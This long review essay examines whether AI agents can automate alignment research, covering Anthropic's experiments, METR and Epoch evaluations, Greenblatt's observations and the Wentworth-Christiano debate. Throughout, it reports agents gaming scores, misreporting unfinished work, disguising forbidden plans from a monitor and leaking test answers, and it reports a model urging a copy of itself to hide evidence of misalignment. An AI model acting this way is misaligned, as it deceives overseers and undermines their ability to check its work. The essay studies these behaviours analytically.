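Wen and colleagues tested the agents' two best methods for the chat task on mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Anthropic described the code score as still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

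The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within random variation. They suspected that the model's guesses were too uncertain to correct the labels because it had to choose A or B in a single word, without reasoning. That may be so, but a method saves less human labour than the headline figure suggests if experts must adapt it to each new model.

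In its announcement, Anthropic called the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top ideas. The method treats the teacher as unreliable. Its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best method's 0.97, so nobody has reported whether the best method works on a commercial model.

### Cheating that nobody had predicted

The agents also found ways to raise the score without doing what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and used that answer instead of the teacher's labels. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which is a good way to check code but doesn't show how to learn from a weak teacher. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by luck,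 and they worked out some of the hidden answers from how the score changed between submissions.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, despite putting substantial effort into making the tasks resistant to hacking. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits they used their submissions more carefully.

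The usual safeguard against shortcuts is to test a method on somewhat different data. This failed for mathematics and code, where methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on harder or newer problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore used the chat task, which was harder to cheat on, for the main result. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks, but the researchers recognised them only afterwards, so readers have to trust that they recognised them all. The good results on entirely new tasks are some reassurance, because a trick specific to chat data shouldn't help with mathematics.

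### Reducing ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from a stand-in problem to faults that people want to remove from models. The researchers picked ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 find ways to train small open models to show less of each.

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
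|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
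| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that starts at 0.6 on a benchmark and reaches 0.8 has closed half of it. The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives about 50%, while an ordinary average would give 60%. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on any one of the benchmarks.

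Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Methods that passed were then used to train the target model for up to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and an evaluator that the agents couldn't alter scored the result.

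For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. Gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model for several turns, and an AI judge grades the conversation. The trained models did better on almost every fault.

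This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and hadn't just learned the tests, but the result depended on having several benchmarks. When the researchers gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap. The negative figure means it did worse than no training at all.

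A higher score also stopped predicting better behaviour at some point. Petri's judge rated the untrained model 7.5 for deception, on a scale where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. Across the two faults tested, almost all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The researchers checked only four methods for each fault, so they couldn't tell whether progress beyond that point had stalled or had become too slow to see.

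All ten methods also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points on half of the faults. They passed the check on general abilities because its test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than this check can support.

### The comparison with human researchers

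Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way as the agents' methods. On each of the seven faults, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

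The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix them, whereas the agents had about 150 attempts per fault to find out what went wrong. This difference matters a lot because the scoring rule gives zero to any method that does poorly on even one benchmark. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

Taking the best of 150 attempts also inflates a score. If 150 methods were equally good, and random error in the scoring had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

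The deception chart in Anthropic's announcement gives a more dramatic impression. It compares the average of the agents' best methods over several runs (85%) with the average of all the human ideas (20%). According to the text, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. That human idea did remarkably well for a single blind attempt.

Another result suggests that the agents didn't need people to give them starting ideas. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. However, every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and the agents relied heavily on it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. So the agents were very good at improving known approaches to known problems, which is a large part of ordinary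 research but a smaller part of what the skeptics worry about.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the test closest to the companies' plan, a slightly weaker model had to improve a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It could only create training data, not new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten faults together.

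After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic wrote that this made Sonnet 5's solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than the company's own procedure.

That figure compares two different jobs. Anthropic's procedure has to make a model behave well in every situation its users might create, while Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving the score on one audit of ten faults. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The result is still notable because, if it holds up, a current model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger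 one when somebody has already listed the faults and built a way to detect them.

The researchers also ran week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which showed how much depends on anticipating ways to score well without solving the problem. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 on a combined measure of safety, while the best one they accepted got 22. They rejected the higher-scoring submission because the model had started to refuse harmless requests, which is the easiest way to look safe. Without a check they had built to catch this, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better score.

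### How often the agents cheated

After the main runs, Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan from its reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. The researchers reported none of the 39 as their result, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its fault.

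The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but added that future models might not. Chen and colleagues noted that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Resubmitting a method to get a better score is a common bad practice among human researchers too. Disguising a forbidden plan is more worrying, because the agents did it to a reviewer whose approval was one of the main safeguards. The agents were trying to raise a score and a rule was in the way, which is enough to explain their behavior without assuming a hidden long-term aim.

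### What the change of title conceded

By November the paper's title had changed from "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" to "Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures". The new abstract adds "largely" to the claim that the methods preserve general capability, and it describes the human researchers' methods as one-shot. The cheating figures and the stated limitations didn't change. The first version already included a warning that the results might not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, so the new title matches the text better without withdrawing a finding.

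"Well-characterized" covers only faults that people have noticed, defined and learned to measure, such as sycophancy. It leaves out faults too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that some of these could become dangerous in more capable models.

The paper goes too far in describing this kind of research as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. Fallible humans chose the benchmarks and checked them by reading about 25 examples from each, and some of the benchmarks use AI judges for grading. Benchmarks are valuable because they apply the same standard every time, but that standard can still be wrong.

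### Similar work elsewhere

Both studies came at least partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Wen and Kirchner worked on both. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) also came at least partly from the programme. Its agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. Benton was also an author of the April study. Because the three projects share a programme and some researchers, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

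Anthropic has released the code for all three, so others can repeat the work, but no outside replication seems to have appeared yet. Other major AI companies don't appear to have published a comparable experiment on alignment either. Chen and colleagues do cite *PostTrainBench* (2026), another group's test of whether agents can train language models, as an earlier case of agents prone to cheating.

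### Who designs the test

Supporters of the plan can fairly claim that AI agents now do real alignment research. The agents proposed, tested and revised methods themselves, and some of those methods worked on tasks and models the agents had never seen. They did this despite sometimes cheating, which suggests that an imperfectly aligned AI can be useful when people can check its results. Leike's hope in 2022 that companies could turn computing power into alignment progress has come true for problems that can be scored.

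Skeptics can correctly reply that the prediction about quality was never about scored work, and that the agents tried to game the scoring in ways its designers did not expect. The remaining disagreement is about how much of alignment research people can turn into problems that can be scored.

Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, divides the field in a way that shows why this matters. It separates empirical from conceptual research, much as Carlsmith does, and adds direct alignment work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by creating training data for it.

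Anthropic's agents did empirical and direct work. Cotton-Barratt groups the design of benchmarks with conceptual research, although in current practice it is closely intertwined with experiments and often the hardest part of them. He separates it because he finds it easy to imagine AI automating the rest of empirical work without it. On this view, rapid progress by agents makes all of alignment research easy except the part that relies on judgement, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors that human reviewers miss.

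Wen and colleagues hope to get past this limit with the methods their agents were looking for. If a weak teacher can reliably train a strong student, people could use the same technique to train an AI to judge research that they can't score. Anthropic's example is teaching Claude to scope research projects. But the PGR depends on knowing how well the student would do with correct labels, and nobody has those labels for a question such as which project is worth pursuing. Researchers would have to develop the method on problems with known answers and trust it to carry over to problems without them. In April the best method's PGR fell by half from mathematics to code, and the researchers could tell only because both tasks had an answer key.

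## How AI does on research tasks that are hard to score

When a task has no answer key, someone has to read the AI's work and judge it. This is slow, so there are fewer results on such tasks than on scored ones, and most of these results concern research in general rather than alignment. They still help test the prediction about quality. If that prediction is right, AI's work should get worse as checking gets harder, and readers should miss more of its faults on a first reading.

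Broad measures of progress fit the first part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The group warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

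Neither finding isolates the effect of being hard to check. Workplace tasks are usually vaguer than benchmark tasks, depend more on unwritten knowledge, and resemble the model's training tasks less. A model could do badly for any of these reasons even if its results were easy to check.

### Work that only looks finished

In an April 2026 Redwood Research post about AI systems that oversell their work, Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. He based it mostly on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large projects where agents worked by themselves.

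In one small research project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and then test some related ideas. The reversal curse is the finding that a language model which has learned that A is B often can't work out that B is A. Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report.

In another case, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample. It pointed out no problems until he asked whether there were any, and then it named the flaw immediately.

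Greenblatt had a similar experience after several agents had tried in parallel to raise the same score. One got a much better result by blatantly cheating. Another AI, which had to merge the approaches and describe their differences, didn't clearly flag the cheating, so Greenblatt wasted time having it tune the merged version. This AI also identified the cheating as soon as he asked.

To stop agents from quitting early, Greenblatt gave them a checklist and let them finish only after they had written a statement that they had completed all of it. Sometimes they wrote the statement when it was plainly false. They also justified stopping by citing time limits that didn't exist. His final setup mostly kept agents from quitting early, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

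Greenblatt thought the models barely tried on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual work and writing, and he suspected a partly different cause. This observation is closest to Wentworth's prediction, but the post describes it in much less detail than the programming failures, so it is hard to judge how bad the conceptual work was.

Greenblatt also thinks AI is improving faster at making its work look good than at doing good work, especially where checking is hard. By the time AI can do all of AI research, he expects that even highly capable systems may produce sloppy work that looks fine. He calls this situation "Slopolis" and considers it much the same as Wentworth's concern, but he is more hopeful that some people at AI companies would notice and that countermeasures would help.

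### How much one person's experience can show

The post contains few measurements, and Greenblatt says his way of using AI is unusual. He pushes models to the limit of their abilities, often on tasks unlike those Anthropic mainly designs them for. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of the behavior he describes. Some people had also told him that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, oversold its work less.

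Many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe that current models try to do what they are supposed to do. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor to the models Greenblatt had used, its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure. Greenblatt, going only by public documents, guessed that it was somewhat better, but not hugely. One of his reasons, which applies to every new model, was that bad behaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and people give better models harder tasks. A model can therefore improve on a fixed set of tests while its users see about as much trouble as before.

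Readers of Greenblatt's Redwood Research post disagreed mainly about the cause of the behaviour he described. One asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Another thought Greenblatt was too lenient in blaming mostly "subconscious" habits, because everything he described would fit a model doing its best to get whatever training rewarded. Someone from AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public, had seen related behaviour, including agents in a hacking challenge that simply set its tasks to "completed".

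Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for these models. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than doing the work. Conceptual alignment research is an example. So if AI agents become reliable programmers by April 2027, that would fit his forecast but be little evidence for or against the prediction about alignment research.

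### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models more systematically by giving them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. Each task had a rubric listing what the work had to get right, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could leave the task to the AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

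The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. The prediction implies this pattern, although the tasks that required judgement may simply have been harder.

In November Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models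 reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's results fit the weaker version of the prediction better than Wentworth's, at least for the kind of research Epoch does, because a model that meets about 82% of an employer's requirements isn't producing mostly wrong or empty work. The standard is also strict, because a single serious fault makes a piece of work unacceptable.

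Some of the faults were also easy to see. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a chart that it no longer communicated effectively, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Fable's chart was poor work but not slop, because nobody who looked at it would mistake it for a good one.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Readers would have been misled about the models unless they looked into the setup. People make this kind of mistake too, and Hong and colleagues don't say how often the AI did, but this is a clear example of what Wentworth predicted.

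The models' preference for their own work could matter more than any single error. If an AI that helps to choose between research ideas consistently picks its own over better ones, producing more ideas won't help much. Epoch could test whether this is favouritism or poor taste by hiding who made each piece of work and including some by other models. A model with poor taste might choose badly regardless of who made the work.

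### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tested skills closer to those that alignment research needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

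METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement, including designing new evaluations of AI and rating philosophical arguments. METR's researchers scored the evaluation designs and considered none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at rating the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

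These results are probably the most relevant to alignment so far. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the bottleneck, and rating philosophical arguments is at least similar to judging conceptual alignment research.

The models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated evaluation designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It isn't clear how a design could be above the bar if nobody finds it useful, unless METR's bar doesn't require usefulness. Still, the change is evidence against the view that AI can't improve without automatic scoring. Nobody can tell from it whether improvement is slower than on scored tasks, because there is no common scale for the two. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

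Epoch's results also suggest improvement. The best average rose from 65% to about 82% between October and November, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that AI already does well makes the average understate progress.

But Wentworth's prediction could hold even if AI keeps improving, because it requires only that the work look better than it is. METR's researchers could tell that the evaluations weren't useful, so most of those designs may have been bad in ways an expert can see. To measure slop, METR would need to score each design twice, once after a quick first reading and again after somebody had built and used the evaluation. Wentworth is right about this kind of work if only the first score rises from model to model, and probably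 wrong if both rise together.

### Cheating and misreported results

AI agents oversell their research even when experiments have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That technique has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement it had brought. Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", answers the question in their title.

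These agents could measure their progress, but they needed a new idea and didn't find a good one. Anthropic's agents also worked on scored alignment problems and did well, largely by improving known methods. Some of AI's weakness on open-ended research may therefore come from a lack of originality, and not only from the lack of a score. The comparison is demanding, however, because the technique is a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and many human ideas presumably don't work that well.

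A broader study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), followed AI-run projects from idea to finished paper. It found that an automated reviewer's verdict couldn't be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who also considered the projects' underlying materials could identify several kinds of failure. It also concluded that computing power wasn't the bottleneck.

In June 2026, METR (2026) showed how far cheating can distort an estimate of a model's ability. METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

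| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, but an evaluator who missed the cheating would have given the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's usual method gives. METR could look for cheating because it had a record of what the model did and clear rules about what was allowed, but people reading an AI's research report often have neither.

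OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, but would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either less cheating or better hiding.

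Developers also test models on impossible tasks, where a model can either say it can't do the task or cheat. According to Greenblatt, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of such tasks even when clearly instructed not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This shows that clear instructions don't reliably prevent cheating, but it doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary research, where an honest solution usually exists. On some of his own very hard tasks, which had no clean automatic score, Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time.

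### Lack of skill, lack of effort or the wrong training

There are three plausible explanations for this. The models may lack the skill to do the work or to see what is wrong with it. They may have the skill but make too little effort. Or training may have taught them to make work look good, as Wentworth's argument about biased graders implies. The difference matters because general progress in AI should reduce errors caused by a lack of skill, but if models have learned to make work look good, more capable ones may just be more convincing.

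A simple first test is to ask the model about its work. If it immediately names a flaw it hadn't mentioned, as in Greenblatt's dataset, it had the skill to recognise the flaw. But asking whether there are any issues also hints that there are some. An AI once repeatedly asked Greenblatt where the problem was when there wasn't one. A proper test would also ask models the same question about sound work and count the false alarms. Researchers could have asked GPT-6 Astra why so many of its failed runs had returned nothing.

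Researchers can easily vary a model's effort by giving it more time and stricter instructions, then see whether its work improves. Greenblatt's checklists got Opus 4.5 to finish more of its tasks, so some of the missing work was within its ability. He also noticed that it often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He suspected that it had learned this in training, where running out may have led to a bad grade. In Owen and Bye's test, by contrast, expensive experiments didn't produce a good idea, which points to a lack of skill.

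Greenblatt virtually never saw a model say that it was unsure whether it had done a good job. A model that merely couldn't judge its work should sometimes be too modest about good results, so the errors may reflect a bias towards success. Researchers could measure this by planting bugs in the agents' experiments, with half the bugs making the results look better than they are and half making them look worse. If the agents find and report mostly the bugs that make their results look worse, they are biased towards success. Human researchers may well have the same bias, so the experiment would need a human group for comparison.

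Only a training experiment could show that grading causes the overselling. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with graders who read the work quickly for one copy and graders who check it thoroughly for the other. If the first copy oversells more on new tasks of equal difficulty, the quick grading is the cause. Greenblatt heard reports that Codex oversold less but was also less competent on vaguely specified tasks, which hint that a less skilled model doesn't necessarily oversell more. These reports are second-hand and compare products that differ in many other ways.

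Training currently seems the best explanation for much of the overselling and early stopping, because the models so often recognise the problem when asked. A lack of skill seems enough to explain the unoriginal research ideas and the evaluations that METR's staff couldn't use. One of Greenblatt's commenters argued that the lack of skill may be the more serious safety problem because it is harder to see. People notice when an AI claims to have finished something it hasn't, and companies have commercial reasons to fix that. An AI that stopped doing this might still produce flawed alignment proposals that look right to people and to the AI itself.

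## Whether checking research is easier than doing it

A flawed alignment proposal does little harm if the people reviewing it notice the flaw. Leike thought they often would, because evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. Researchers usually shorten this to "verification is easier than generation", where generation means producing research and verification means establishing whether it is correct. People on both sides use the phrase for at least four different claims, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

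### Four claims that people confuse

The most modest claim is that checking takes less effort than doing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a visitor can quickly see whether it works.

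Checking research can be easier than doing it and still take more time than reviewers have, which people sometimes overlook. Suppose a paper takes 100 days to write and one day to check properly. If AI agents produce 1,000 such papers a week, reviewers need 1,000 working days to check each week's output. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, described in his newsletter an economics paper about the arrival of very capable AI. In the paper's account, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while human biology limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The paper concludes that people's capacity to verify work will replace intelligence as the limit on economic growth.

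A third claim is that checking is reliable, meaning that reviewers accept few enough bad proposals that a company can safely act on whatever passes. A visitor to a website can see that it works but can't tell whether it has security holes. Software tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but writing down exactly what the program should do is often as much work as writing the program.

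Finally, people may be able to check AI-made work with help from other AI systems, even where they would fail alone. The companies' plan depends heavily on this claim, and it will work only if that help makes checking reliable, at least for the few proposals on which a company would stake everything. Most of the debate has nevertheless been about whether checking research is easier than doing it.

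That claim owes some of its appeal to computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory can't be used to determine whether alignment is one of them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

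Defenders of the claim that checking is easier reasonably reply that a reviewer can reject work. If someone submits a program that stops only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, the reviewer can turn it down and ask for a simpler one. A reviewer can therefore do well even in a difficult field by accepting only work that is easy to check. This helps with alignment if at least one good solution comes in a form that people can check, and nobody knows whether one does.

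### The exchange under Leike's proposal

Much of the dispute goes back to the 2022 comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that if developers select alignment strategies that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select for strategies that fool the reviewer. He concluded that evaluation isn't really easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main problem.

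Goodhart's law holds that a stand-in for something people value stops being a good stand-in once they optimize hard for it. Wentworth had illustrated it a couple of weeks earlier, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, with a story about a Soviet factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel.

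Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, answered Wentworth. He listed several ways that delegating alignment could fail, including the difficulty of telling what counts as progress. But he thought it was an open question how severe Goodhart's law would be in this particular technical field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, even without a formal theorem to check. In some other fields, all work depends on complicated judgements, and checking it isn't much easier than doing it. Christiano guessed that alignment was somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

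Wentworth attributed the difference between fields to their definitions. Mathematics and physics have exact definitions that hold up even when someone searches hard for a loophole. Alignment researchers don't yet have such definitions for the things they care about, just as the Soviet planners had none for a useful nail. Christiano replied that people can also recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one. He added that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation".

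Christiano seems right about that. A lack of exact definitions makes both doing and checking research harder, but Wentworth didn't show that it makes them equally hard. Wentworth's point better supports the claim that checking is unreliable, because without an exact definition a reviewer has to judge work by how it looks, and training improves how it looks.

Leike and the later reviewer of the 2023 post both objected to Wentworth's conclusion on the grounds that people who found a good proposal would struggle to convince anyone else. The difficulty therefore applies to human research too. Another commenter distinguished the two cases, arguing that people make honest mistakes but are unlikely to have selected their proposals for looking safe while being unsafe. Readers of human research rely partly on the author's good faith without noticing, and they may not be able to rely on an AI's.

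### Counting the proposals that only look right

One commenter tried to express the problem in numbers. Consider every possible text of 10,000 bits, which is enough for roughly 200 words. There are 2^10,000 of them. Perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are correct and would lead to an aligned AI. If all the correct ones also look promising, the share of promising proposals that are correct is

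2^100 ÷ 2^200 = 2^−100, or about one in 10^30.

One bit of selection halves a set of candidates, so narrowing the 2^200 promising proposals down to the correct ones takes 100 bits. Selecting further for appearance can't provide those bits, because the reviewer already approves of all the promising proposals. The bits have to come from something else, such as a tendency in the AI to look for what is true.

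The commenter thought developers could plausibly find those 100 bits somehow. An AI that worked like the most truthful human researchers would be aligned enough, in the commenter's view, because those researchers reach only a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas, and most of the ideas in that part are correct.

Another participant asked whether the wrong proposals would survive a week of study by somebody like Christiano, or only the quick look they would get in training. The guesses that followed were that perhaps 2^300 proposals would persuade a reviewer in a training loop, 2^250 would persuade Christiano after a day's thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. On those figures, only about one in 10^15 of the proposals that still persuaded him after five years would be correct.

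Wentworth made the same argument without the figures. He reasoned that there are a huge number of possible documents, and that adding a complicated requirement exponentially reduces the number that qualify. Documents that both look good and are good must therefore be exponentially rarer than documents that look good.

Christiano pointed out that the count applies equally to a human author. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment research, almost all of it is persuasive but bad, which he considered only partly true. The count is also the same however clever the author is, which he took as a sign that it leaves out what matters. Instead of relying on the count, he suggested thinking about delegating work to sociopathic people. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. In a long evaluation,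 where equally well-informed critics point out flaws, he expected good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer quite quickly, though how quickly would depend on the kind of work.

Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they don't have to judge a proposal by the finished text alone. They can also lay out their reasoning for readers who know what to look for, and a whole line of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a human line of thought than to actually think that way.

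The count is weak evidence of how often an AI would be wrong, because authors don't pick documents at random. Nearly all possible texts that a layperson would accept as a mathematical proof are nonsense, yet most published theorems are true, because mathematicians are trying to prove true things. The commenter is still right on the more limited point that people can't distinguish correct proposals from merely convincing ones by appearance alone. Confidence that a proposal is correct has to come partly from how the AI works or from evidence outside the proposal.

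Wentworth and Christiano ended their exchange still disagreeing. Christiano thought that whether delegating alignment work is easier than doing it depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment. He described the opposing view as holding that evaluation is no easier than generation until people are almost perfect at evaluation, and called this obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

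### What gets past the reviewer

Leike then distinguished a strong version of his claim from a weak one. In the strong version, people can always tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, training on human judgements should in principle be enough to align the first AI research system. Leike thought it was probably false, though he wasn't certain of this for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

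He also explained that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because it may lead a company to build a dangerous system and think it is safe. A company that rejects too many good proposals can use more computing power to generate more.

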